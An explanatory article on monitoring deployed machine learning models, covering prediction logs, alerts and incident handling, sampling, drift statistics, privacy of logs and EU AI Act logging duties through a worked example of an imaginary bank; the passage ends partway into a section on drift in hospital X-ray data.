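# Monitoring machine learning models after deployment: prediction logs, real-time and scheduled review, and human decisions on incidents

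## How a deployed model is watched, from prediction to incident

Monitoring a machine learning model means recording what it does once an organisation has put it to use, checking those records for signs of failure, and deciding how to respond to any failures found. Engineers build a machine learning model by fitting the parameters of a mathematical function to past examples, rather than by writing out rules as they would for a conventional program. They call the model's output for a new input a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. A prediction may be the probability that a borrower will default or the category a letter belongs to. A model is deployed once its predictions affect real customers, staff or decisions. It is then part of a larger system that includes the software that prepares its inputs, the servers it runs on, the applications that use its outputs and the people who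 act on them.

An imaginary bank receives one million customer messages a day. A model sends each message to one of several queues, such as payments, mortgages, replacement cards or stolen cards. It sends 2% of them, or 20,000 a day, to the wrong queue. Each day staff review 1,000 messages chosen at random and note where each should have gone. On average they find 20 mistakes and miss the other 19,980. The bank learns the final outcome of a case, meaning which department was the right one, only when the case closes, about 30 days after the message arrives. At any moment, about 30 million messages have no final outcome yet, and about 600,000 of them went to the wrong queue.

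### Failure without an error message

None of those 600,000 mistakes produces an error message. A conventional program often stops or returns an error code when it meets a situation its programmers did not foresee, but the sorting model returns a queue for any text it receives, and a wrong queue has the same form as a right one. Suppose an update to the bank's app cuts off every message after 100 characters. The model would still return valid queue names at its usual speed, based on the shortened messages. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such cases silent failures. It attributes them to the many things besides code that affect a model's behaviour: the data it receives in use, the environment the system operates in, the downstream applications, and the feedback created by the system's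 own use.

Ordinary software monitoring can miss a model's mistakes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a handbook chapter on how the company's engineers keep its services running, lists the four most important quantities to track: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (how often requests fail) and saturation (how full the service is). If the bank's share of wrongly sorted messages doubled overnight from 2% to 4%, another 20,000 messages a day would go to the wrong queue, and the usual readings for all four could stay the same. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* does count a response as an error if it reports success but carries the wrong content, and adds that only an end-to-end test of the service can detect this. Such a test is easy to write for a web page, because the engineer knows what the page should contain, but nobody knows the right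 queue for a new message until someone has read it.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the infrastructure gives consistent service, and functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. The bank needs both, since a server failure would delay every stolen-card report at once.

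Unlike the bank's model, which picks from a list, a generative system writes open-ended text or other content, so a person or a second model must judge the meaning of an output to check it. An agent is a generative system that plans and uses tools over many steps. It can reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action, so Naveed and colleagues include the whole sequence of steps among the things to watch.

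### Testing, monitoring and audit

Before release, the bank's engineers would have tested the model on old messages for which staff had already recorded the right queue. The test gives an error rate for those messages under those conditions. Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that many AI systems may give different outputs for the same input. Monitoring continues the measurement after release, but this is much harder because new messages don't come with the right answers.

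The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes development testing, validation, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Three US bank regulators address the guidance mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Developers test a model as they build it. Validation critically assesses the model's design, reliability and limits. It generally comes before first use, although a bank with an urgent need may start using the model sooner under tighter restrictions or closer monitoring. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, and can be part of development testing or later monitoring. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether the model still performs as expected as products, clients and markets change.

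Internal auditors evaluate whether the people responsible for developing and validating a model do that work rigorously and follow the bank's policies. They generally do not repeat the work themselves. At the imaginary bank, the staff who read 1,000 messages a day are monitoring, and an auditor would check that they draw the messages at random and that somebody acts on what they find. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators do not treat the guidance as an enforceable standard, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope. Elsewhere, the distinction between monitoring and auditing is less settled, and specialists at NIST's 2025 workshops were still asking how the two differ.

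### Checks, alerts and incidents

Real-time monitoring checks a model as it makes predictions. For every message the bank receives, a program can confirm that the text is not empty and that the output names an existing queue. Scheduled review checks accumulated records at fixed intervals, as in the daily reading of 1,000 messages or a monthly comparison with closed cases. Many organisations combine the two. A guardrail is an automatic check that blocks or changes an output before it takes effect. The bank's guardrail sends every message containing the word "stolen" to the stolen-cards queue, whatever queue the model returned.

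An alert is an automatic notice from a rule or detector that something may be wrong. At Google, an alert is a ticket, an email or a page (a call to the engineer on duty), and the person who receives it must first find out whether there is a real problem. An incident is an event that an organisation has judged to need a response because it caused or could cause harm. Many alerts never lead to an incident, and some incidents begin without an alert, such as when a customer phones to complain.

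People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes "AI incident" as a fairly new term without a clear definition, and note that each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. If two organisations each report ten incidents, they may not have counted the same kind of event.

### The six stages

Naveed and colleagues divide the work of monitoring into six stages according to function, and they classify how far software carries out each one.

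| Stage | What happens | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Define | People choose what to measure, what counts as normal and where the limits lie | Mostly manual for the choice of measures; partly automated for baselines and limits |
| Observe | Software collects inputs, outputs and signals from the system | Partly automated; fully automated for the interception of requests and responses |
| Detect | Tests and rules turn the signals into possible findings | Mostly automated |
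| Notify | Alerts, reports and dashboards bring the findings to people | Fully automated for alerts, partly for reports; dashboards mostly need a person to look |
| Analyse | Investigators establish whether a finding is valid, how serious it is and what caused it | Largely manual or partly automated |
| Respond | People or programs change the system to limit or mend the fault | Fully automated for guardrails; partly or fully for retraining |

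These levels are based on claims in the sources, many of them vendors' product pages, which the reviewers did not verify. The last row also looks more advanced than it is, because guardrails and automated retraining are nearly the only responses the sources describe, and both usually carry out an action that someone chose in advance. A person still has to handle failures outside the conditions that were foreseen.

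The problem the sources report most often is in analysis. Of the 94 sources, 31 report trouble tracing a fault to the component where it began, partly because most monitoring covers only part of the system. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers (data preparation, the model itself, the steps of an agent, the servers, and the business application), and no source covers all five. The comparison is a little harsh because only some systems have an agent layer, but only eight sources cover even four. An investigator who sees a change in the model's outputs may therefore have no record of the app update that caused it.

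### One stolen card

A customer writes to a bank: "Someone took my bag on the train and my card was in it. How do I get a new one?" The bank's model sends the message to the replacement-cards queue, where staff reply within two working days, instead of the stolen-cards queue, where a clerk would have blocked the card within minutes.

The define stage took place months earlier. The team that runs the model decided to count the mistakes in the daily sample, took 20 as normal, and set an alert for 35 or more. A manager in card services asked for a second alert for every stolen-card report that a reviewer finds in another queue, whatever the day's total. The first rule came from the figures, but the second came from knowing what a thief can do with a working card in two days, which is why choosing measures remains largely a human task.

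Observation takes a fraction of a second. Software saves the message, the queue and the model version in the prediction log, which records each input, each output and the circumstances that produced the output. Nothing in the entry distinguishes it from the other 999,999 logged that day.

At the detect stage, the real-time checks flag nothing. The text is not empty, the queue exists, and the guardrail is not triggered because the customer did not write "stolen". The only remaining check is the daily sample, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including this message. Otherwise, the mistake is discovered later, when a clerk opens the message on Thursday, the customer telephones about payments she never made, or the error appears in the figures when the case closes. Suppose the sample does include the message. On Wednesday morning, a reviewer reads it and marks it as a stolen card.

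The day's sample contains 21 mistakes, far too few for the first rule. The second rule applies, and software alerts the analyst on duty.

The analyst begins with triage, an initial sorting of alerts into those to dismiss, investigate or escalate. Security operations centres (teams that watch computer systems for attacks) do the same. If the customer had already reported the theft by telephone, the card would no longer work, the replacement queue would be the right one, and the alert would be a false alarm, one raised when nothing that matters is wrong. But the card is still active, so the analyst blocks it and looks for a cause. The analyst searches the log for messages that describe a theft in other words and finds 60 in the replacement queue since Monday, compared with almost none in earlier weeks. The team had put a new version of the model into service on Monday.

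Those 60 messages over two days raise the overall share of mistakes from 2% to 2.003%, a change too small to detect in a daily sample of 1,000. The chance that two days' samples would include any of the 60 was about 6%, so the bank found this fault through a good deal of luck as well as its rule about severity.

The analyst has identified when the fault began, its probable cause and 60 customers whose cards a thief may be using, and passes the case to the manager in card services. The case becomes an incident when the manager judges that it needs a response. If the search had found only a single odd message among the day's 20,000 mistakes, the manager might have closed the case once the card was safe, since the bank already accepts an error rate of 2%.

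In response, staff block the remaining 59 cards and telephone their owners. Engineers return the earlier version of the model to service and extend the guardrail to phrases such as "took my bag". The guardrail then redirects any message containing those phrases without human approval. Messages with wording it doesn't cover, such as "my purse has gone", still depend on the model.

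## What a prediction log records and what it leaves out

The bank's analyst could find 60 misplaced theft reports because the bank had decided months earlier to save the text of every message in the prediction log, along with its queue and the model version. If the bank had saved only the queue names, the analyst would have had no text to search and would have blocked one card instead of 60.

The bank also keeps a system log, metrics and an audit trail, but only the prediction log links a customer's words to the queue the model chose. When the message about the stolen bag arrived on Tuesday afternoon, the server software wrote in the system log that it had answered a request in 84 milliseconds without an error. A counter of messages per minute went up by one. That counter is a metric, a number computed from many events, so nobody can use it to recover a single message. The message was not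 recorded in the audit trail, which contains the actions of people with authority over the system, such as the engineer who put the new version into service on Monday and the manager who approved it. An outsider can later use the audit trail to check who did what.

### One record, field by field

The model gives each queue a score between 0 and 1. A message goes to the stolen-cards queue if that queue's score reaches 0.40, even when another queue scores higher, because a missed theft costs more than an unnecessary call. Otherwise it goes to the queue with the highest score.

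| Field | Entry for the stolen-bag message | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:06:31 | Did the mistake come before or after a known change? |
| Request identifier | A code that no other message has | Which case, complaint or outcome belongs to this prediction? |
| Model version | Sorter 15 | Which model made the mistake? |
| Data-pipeline version | Text preparation 8 | Did the software that prepares the text change? |
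| Input as the model received it | The full text of the message | Would the model repeat the mistake on the same input? |
| Score | Replacement cards 0.58, stolen cards 0.37 | How close was the decision? |
| Threshold | 0.40 for stolen cards | Would a different limit have caught it? |
| Action taken | Replacement-cards queue, no guardrail | What happened to the customer? |
| Human override | "Stolen card", reviewer 12, Wednesday, 09:40 | Who disagreed with the model, and when? |

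This message missed the stolen-cards queue by 0.03. Since the log holds the scores for every message, the team can count how many of last month's messages would have changed queues if the limit had been 0.35, and staff can read some of them to see how many reported real thefts. If the log held only the queue names, engineers would have to run the whole month through the model again, which requires both the old model and the old inputs.

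The prediction log must record the input the model received, which may differ from what the customer sent. For example, an app update might cut every message short before it reaches the model, while the app's database still holds the full text. An investigator who reads the full text would see a clear report of a theft and blame the model. The input in the prediction log would stop in the middle of a sentence, which suggests the app is at fault.

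A version number is useful only if it leads to further records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, pairs the log of predictions with identifiers for each dataset, a history of training experiments, and a run identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they built the model. The bank can then trace a message sent to the wrong queue back to Sorter 15, and from there to the messages Sorter 15 was trained on. It might find that very few of those messages describe a theft without using the word "stolen".

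The log should keep the reviewer's correction alongside the model's original answer. If the correction replaced that answer, the record would show a correct prediction, and the mistake would be left out of the error count.

### Joining a record to its outcome

The case closes about 30 days after the message arrives, and the case-handling software stores the request identifier and the department that settled the case. A program uses the identifier to find the prediction record and add the department to it. The bank can then compare that department with the model's prediction and compute an error rate for each model version.

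Without an identifier, the bank can't always match cases to messages by customer and date, because a customer who wrote three times in one day has three records and perhaps only one case. People often write again because their first message went to the wrong place, so the unmatched records probably contain a higher rate of mistakes than the rest, and dropping them would make the model look better than it is.

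A missing version field causes a different problem. Suppose the bank runs an old and a new version side by side, each on half the messages, with error rates of 2% for the old one and 3% for the new one. Without the version field, the bank sees only the combined rate of 2.5% and can't tell whether one version is worse or the messages have become harder for both.

Complete records can also mislead if someone reads them too early. Wrongly sorted cases tend to stay open longer because staff must first move them. Suppose that 25 days after a given Monday, 40% of the correctly sorted cases have closed but only 20% of the wrongly sorted ones. The bank then has outcomes for 392,000 correct predictions and 4,000 mistakes, which gives an error rate of about 1% when the true rate is 2%. The bank can avoid this by grouping outcomes by the day the message arrived and waiting until nearly all of that day's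 cases have closed.

### Prompts, tool calls and traces

For a language model, the bank would replace the scores and threshold in the record with the prompt (including any standing instructions that its engineers put before the customer's words), the response, and the settings that control how much randomness the model uses. The same prompt can produce different responses, so an investigator who has only the prompt cannot be sure of recreating what the customer read.

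Many systems also fetch documents for the model to answer from. Naveed and colleagues explain that monitoring must assess the fetching and the writing separately, because a poor answer may come from a missing document, an irrelevant one, or a good one that the model used badly. To tell these causes apart, the bank has to log the documents themselves or record which exact versions were used.

An agent produces a trace, a linked set of records with one for each step. Each record holds the request identifier and a pointer to the previous step. Suppose the bank builds an agent to handle theft reports. It reads the customer's message, looks up their cards, calls a tool that blocks a card, and writes a reply. The customer has two cards, and the agent blocks the wrong one. The reply, "Your card is now blocked", reads well and is true of one of the cards, so the mistake is visible only in the record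 of the tool call, which contains the wrong card number. Naveed and colleagues list other faults that can be hidden in a final response, including loops, needless tool calls and half-finished tasks.

Even a full trace of the agent's steps may leave out the people who work with the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures in shared work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than from a single bad output. If the bank's agent must ask a clerk to approve each block, the trace may contain the word "approved" and the time, but an investigator could not tell from these whether the clerk saw both card numbers or thought that checking them was the agent's job.

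### Storage and sampling

A record like the one in the table takes about 2 KB. A million records a day take 2 GB, or about 730 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk, so the bank doesn't need to discard sorting records to save space. Traces are larger. If an average trace takes 100 KB, a million requests a day would produce 36.5 TB a year, so an organisation might keep only some of the traces.

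Reading the sorting model's messages costs the bank far more than storing them. At one minute per message, two people need a full working day to read the 1,000 messages reviewed daily. Reading all one million in a day would take more than 2,000 people. The bank therefore keeps every message and chooses which ones to read.

In a random sample, every record has the same chance of selection, so the estimated share of mistakes is right on average. The bank's sample of 1,000 contains 20 mistakes on average. On about 19 days in 20, the count falls between 11 and 29, which gives an estimate between 1.1% and 2.9%.

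In a stratified sample, the bank divides the records into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose 50,000 messages a day go to the replacement-cards queue, where a misplaced theft report does the most harm. Staff could read 500 from that queue and 500 from the other 950,000. If they find 25 mistakes in the first batch and 9 in the second, the raw share is 3.4%, which is far too high because half the sample comes from a queue with a higher error rate. Scaling each batch up to the size of its group gives 2,500 and 17,100 mistakes, or 1.96% of all messages. This overall estimate is a little less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, but staff now have a 1 in 100 chance of reading each misplaced theft report instead of 1 in 1,000. Their chance of finding at least one of the 60 within two days rises from 6% to 45%.

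Triggered sampling selects a record when an event flags it, such as a complaint, a guardrail, a human override or a low score. This finds mistakes with little effort, but a log of flagged cases alone cannot give the overall error rate. Suppose a system sorts a million messages a day, a rule flags 500 of them for low scores, and staff find that 150 of those 500 (30%) are in the wrong queue. The other 999,500 messages could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.015% to almost 100%.

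The bank can solve this by also reading some unflagged messages. If it reads 500 chosen at random, each represents 1,999 unflagged messages, so finding 10 mistakes gives an estimate of 19,990. Adding the 150 mistakes among the flagged messages gives 20,140, or 2.01% of all messages. In general, each mistake is weighted by one divided by the probability that its record was sampled. The calculation requires that probability for every record, so the log should include it as a field.

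### When the model's action hides the outcome

The imaginary bank also uses a model to decide on loans. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Of 10,000 applicants, it accepts 7,000 and refuses 3,000. Two years later, 280 of the borrowers, or 4%, have defaulted. The log contains every application, score and decision, but it can never contain a repayment outcome for the 3,000 refused applicants, because they received no loan.

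The log doesn't record whether the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid, so the bank can count the borrowers it should have refused but not the applicants it should have accepted. If a fault made the model refuse everyone who had recently moved house, the default rate among the remaining borrowers could stay at 4% while the bank turned away thousands of people who would have repaid. The share of applicants refused would rise, but it would also rise if riskier people had started to apply.

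If engineers later retrain the model on the borrowers it approved, the new version learns nothing about the kinds of people the old one refused. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company avoids a related problem. The company marks the part of its internet traffic that no model serves and retrains only on that part, so that earlier models do not shape the new data.

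The bank could imitate this by lending to 100 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. If 12 of them defaulted, it would estimate a default rate of 12% for the whole refused group, with a plausible range of about 6% to 18%. At a loss of 5,000 euros each, those defaults would cost 60,000 euros, less the interest from the other 88 loans. The trial also raises an ethical objection, since a default can damage a borrower's finances for years. The bank could limit the trial to applicants just above the 10% line, but then it would learn only about those applicants.

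Cheaper sources of evidence cover a more selected group of applicants. Loan officers sometimes overrule a refusal, and those loans have outcomes, but the officers choose applicants based on information that was not available to the model, such as a new job offer. Data from other lenders cover only the applicants those lenders accepted.

A bank would not leave a random selection of stolen cards active to see whether thieves used them, but it can mark those outcomes as unobservable. An empty outcome field may mean that the outcome is late or that it will never come. A program that reads every empty field as "no default" would count 3,000 refused applicants as people who had repaid.

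### What thirteen practitioners reported

Shome and colleagues interviewed 13 people between December 2024 and March 2025, for 60 to 90 minutes each. All were based in Europe and had worked on at least one machine learning system with real users. They had a median of four years' experience, and their employers included technology firms, banks, healthcare organisations and universities. The study covers more than monitoring, because its subject is what engineers change when they move a model from a notebook into a program that runs unattended. A notebook is an interactive document in which a developer runs code piece by piece and looks at each result. The first author sorted transcript passages into themes and discussed them with the other authors, who settled on 23 changes and seven trade-offs.

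The term "oversight debt" refers to the work of building logs and checks for a program that runs with nobody watching. A developer working in a notebook notices a strange table because it is on the screen. Once the program runs by itself, engineers need logs and checks to catch the same problem. They have to build these even if the notebook code was tidy, so a company that budgets only for cleaning up code will underestimate the work.

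Five of the 13 participants described adding log entries to their training or prediction code. The finding on audit trails rests on a single named example, a participant whose team recorded "which data inputs produced which predictions" and used those records to investigate odd outputs. Shome and colleagues use "audit trail" for records that link an output to its input and pipeline settings, so the term overlaps heavily with "prediction log".

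Another participant described a silent failure. To save time, a development team had deliberately not told the operations team about its decisions. A change to a database query then created a risk of errors that would not stop the system but would make the model less accurate and affect business decisions. The participant put the possible damage at "close to millions of euros", and the company later added automatic alerts. A pipeline-version field could have helped an investigator connect a change in the predictions to the change in the query, but only if someone had assigned a new version number when the query changed. A team that avoids telling its colleagues about changes may not do that.

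The authors recruited participants through professional networks and social media, so the study is not evidence of how common these practices are. The loss is also one person's estimate of what might have happened. The interviews are better evidence of how such failures arise and why some teams keep no log.

### Full logs and privacy

A full log lets an organisation ask questions it did not foresee. The analyst searched for "took my bag" because one customer had used those words, and nobody would have thought to count them beforehand. But anyone who can open the log, including a thief who breaks in, can read 365 million messages a year about debts, divorces, illnesses and stolen cards. Removing names only partly protects customers. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on agents that times and details of activity could identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. They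 also report that the law may forbid sharing logs that contain personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers may prevent sharing too.

Some customers avoid the risk with a zero-retention contract, under which the provider agrees not to keep their prompts and responses once it has answered them. One practitioner whom Shome and colleagues interviewed worked under a similar rule for sensitive client data and had to rely on weaker signals such as user feedback. A provider with such a contract can still run guardrails as requests pass through and count errors and blocked responses. But if it learns on Friday that Monday's version mishandled theft reports, it has no messages to search. Only the customer can then find the people affected, provided it kept its own log.

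A provider that keeps conversations can limit what its staff see of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without staff reading the conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details. Another check removes any description that still contains some, and analysts see only the resulting groups.

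In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which was not visible in any single conversation. Clio's developer ran these tests itself. Clio excludes business customers, including those with zero-retention terms.

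The minimum group size protects privacy by removing rare cases, which can include serious faults. With a minimum of 50, the bank's 60 theft reports might just form a visible group, but a fault that affected ten customers would not appear. The descriptions also don't identify customers, so staff would need another record to find out whom to call.

Researchers outside Anthropic have challenged the strength of this protection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. The average number of vulnerable chats fell as the system analysed more chats. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that opens the system to outside researchers, and reported that external auditors had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues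 reply that the audit did not consider that those researchers, or people they know, might be attackers, and that the pilot's published summaries give such attackers the means and a motive.

Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, so nobody can state it as a guarantee. *Urania* (2025) examines whether similar summaries can meet a mathematical standard called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the standard requires that adding or removing one person's data cannot make any published result more than e^ε times as likely, where ε is a number chosen in advance. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. A summary that reliably mentioned one customer's stolen bag would violate this limit, so the guarantee excludes such details, as Clio's minimum group size does. The bank would still need a searchable log to find a single victim, although both methods could show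 it what its customers write about in general.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act legally requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also support monitoring by both providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Article 12 prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Logs for those systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

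Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the summary in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on machine learning in human resources. National authorities can request access. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Banks keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, and they meet the monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance.

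None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, employment and education. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI within products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The bank's message sorter probably would not count as high-risk. Its loan model probably would, but it would be exempt from the logging duties if the bank put it into service before 2 December 2027 and never changed its design significantly.

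*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12 and still fail to show that effective human oversight, which Article 14 requires, was possible. An entry such as "refusal confirmed, officer 7" proves only that an officer pressed a button. To judge whether the officer could have overruled the model, an authority would need to know what information she had and whether she had the power to change the decision. The paper is interpreting duties that do not yet apply.

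For loans, the six-month minimum is too short. The bank needed two years to observe its 280 defaults, and if it had deleted the log after six months, it would have had no predictions to compare them with. The Act allows a longer period where the system's purpose justifies one, but longer storage puts more personal data at risk. The bank could keep the identifier, version, score, threshold and decision until the loan ends, and delete the application data earlier. It could still calculate how often the model was wrong about its borrowers, but it could no longer test whether a new model would have done better on the old applications.

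## Drift, and what can be known before outcomes arrive

The bank waits about 30 days to learn the right queue for a message and two years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then, its engineers have only the inputs and outputs in the prediction log. They can look for drift, a change in the statistical pattern of the data, by comparing recent records with those from an earlier period, called the reference window. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, explain that organisations use drift as a proxy, or stand-in, for performance because the correct answers are often unavailable while a model runs.

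### Three kinds of drift

Let x be an input, such as a customer's message, and y the correct answer, such as the right queue. P(x) is how often each kind of message arrives, and P(model output) is how often the model returns each queue. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how likely each queue is to be the right one for a message with a particular text.

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs. Suppose the share of customers who open their messages with "Hi" instead of "Dear Sir" rises from 40% to 60%, but they ask about the same things as before. The model returns the same queue for either greeting, and the right queue doesn't depend on the greeting, so only the inputs have changed.

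Prediction drift is a change in P(model output). A fixed model that receives the same mix of inputs returns the same mix of outputs, so prediction drift can occur alone only if somebody has changed the model or its settings. If engineers lower the threshold for the stolen-cards queue from 0.40 to 0.35, more messages go to that queue, even though the mix of messages and the correct queues for them have not changed. An investigator who finds that the outputs have changed but the inputs have not should therefore check the version and threshold fields in the log first.

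Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). Suppose the bank moves questions about home insurance, 3% of all messages, from the payments department to the mortgages department, and nobody tells the team that runs the model. Customers send the same messages and the model returns the same queues with the same scores, but nearly all of those 30,000 messages a day now go to the wrong department. The overall error rate rises from 2% to about 4.9%.

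One event can cause all three. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing. Everyone gains an enquiry, so the inputs change and the model's risk estimates rise. But nobody has become a worse borrower, so three enquiries now indicate less risk than they used to.

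Terms for drift are not standard. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues call prediction drift "label drift", a term that other writers use for a change in the correct answers.

### The population stability index

The bank's app records the page from which a customer writes. In the reference month, 50% of messages came from the payments page, 30% from mortgages and 20% from cards. This week the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI), which lenders commonly use to check credit models, combines these changes into one number:

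PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)

An engineer calculates one product for each group and adds them up.

| Page | Reference share | Current share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Mortgages | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cards | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
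| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one group can't cancel a rise in another. The logarithm depends on the relative change, so a change of ten percentage points adds more for cards than for payments.

Du Pisanie and colleagues use a textbook rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.063 would not raise an alert under this rule. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. A hospital that uses the library would therefore treat a PSI of 0.22 as a significant change, while a lender using the textbook rule would treat it as small.

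The fixed marks also don't adjust for the number of records in the calculation. With only 100 messages in each window and no real change, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 about 8% of the time with three groups and roughly 80% of the time with ten. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one window but not in the other. If the bank adds a savings page to the app and a single customer writes from it, the PSI will be infinite until an engineer merges that page with another group.

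### A two-sample test

A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same source. One way to do this is to shuffle the records. An engineer draws 100 messages from the reference month and 100 from this week and calculates the PSI, which is 0.063 if the samples have the shares in the table. She then mixes all 200 messages, divides them at random into two new groups of 100 and calculates the PSI again. She does this 999 times and counts the shuffles with a PSI of at least 0.063, which would be about 207. She adds one to both numbers to include the original division, which gives 208 out of 1,000, or a p-value of about 0.21. Differences of this size are common by chance, so the test provides little evidence of drift.

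For large samples, a formula can replace the shuffling. According to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-square distribution if nothing has changed. With three groups, the distribution has two degrees of freedom, and a value above 5.99 occurs by chance one time in 20.

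With one million messages in each window, 1/n + 1/m is 0.000002, and the statistic is 0.063 ÷ 0.000002, or about 31,400. The p-value has more than 6,800 zeros after the decimal point, although the shares and the PSI are the same as in the samples of 100. At this volume, the test would detect a move of even 0.2 percentage points from payments to cards, with a p-value of about 0.001.

Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example. If the share of men among a lender's clients moves from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test on samples of 100,000 gives a p-value of 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001, a thousandth of the usual threshold. They believe most practitioners would not call such a client base unstable, and they attribute the rare use of classical tests in credit scoring to this problem.

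The p-value also assumes that the messages are independent draws from one source. A bank's customers write about different things on Mondays and Sundays, so a test that compares those two days will detect a real difference every week. The engineer has to choose a reference window with the same mix of weekdays as the period being tested and, for some products, from the same season. Repeating the test every day also adds false alarms.

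### What a drift score can show about harm

The PSI measures the size of a change, and the p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large by chance. Neither calculation uses the model's mistakes, so the same shift in shares, with a PSI of 0.063, can come with more mistakes or fewer. Suppose the model sorts 1% of messages from the payments page wrongly, 2% from mortgages and 4.5% from cards. Its overall error rate is 2% at the old shares and 2.35% at the new ones, which means 3,500 more mistakes a day. If the error rates are instead 3% for payments and 1% for both mortgages and cards, the overall rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, which means 2,000 fewer mistakes a day.

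Serious faults can also leave the score almost unchanged. The 60 misplaced theft reports, for example, moved only 30 messages a day between queues. If the stolen-cards queue normally receives 5,000 messages a day and the replacement queue 50,000, the PSI for the model's outputs would be about 0.0000002. A significance test on the full million messages would not detect the shift.

Du Pisanie and colleagues review several other measures and propose two. One is an average effect size, which divides the change in each share by that share's standard deviation and does not grow with the number of records. The other is the overlap, the proportion of records that the two distributions have in common. They also discuss the largest relative change in any group. The person responsible for the model sets the limit for this measure, choosing a lower limit where an inaccurate model could lose more money.

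| Measure | Value for the bank's shift | Customary mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.1 | No substantial change |
| Chi-square test, one million messages in each window | 31,400 | 5.99 | Far too large for chance |
| Average effect size | 0.15 | 0.1 | Practically significant |
| Overlap | 90% | None | One message in ten would have to change page |
| Largest relative change | 50%, for cards | Chosen for each model | Depends on the possible loss |

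The effect size and the PSI lead to opposite conclusions about the same shares. An organisation that adopts a measure with its usual threshold has therefore decided how much change to tolerate, perhaps without noticing. To set a limit on relative change, somebody at least has to think about the loss.

An analyst who monitors only the average of a model's outputs can miss a change in the population. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two shifts in a lender's applicants can offset each other and leave the average predicted risk level. For instance, more applicants may have low incomes while more also own their homes.

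### Drift in hospitals during COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers a sudden, obvious change to test these methods on. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores an image with a finding higher than one without it.

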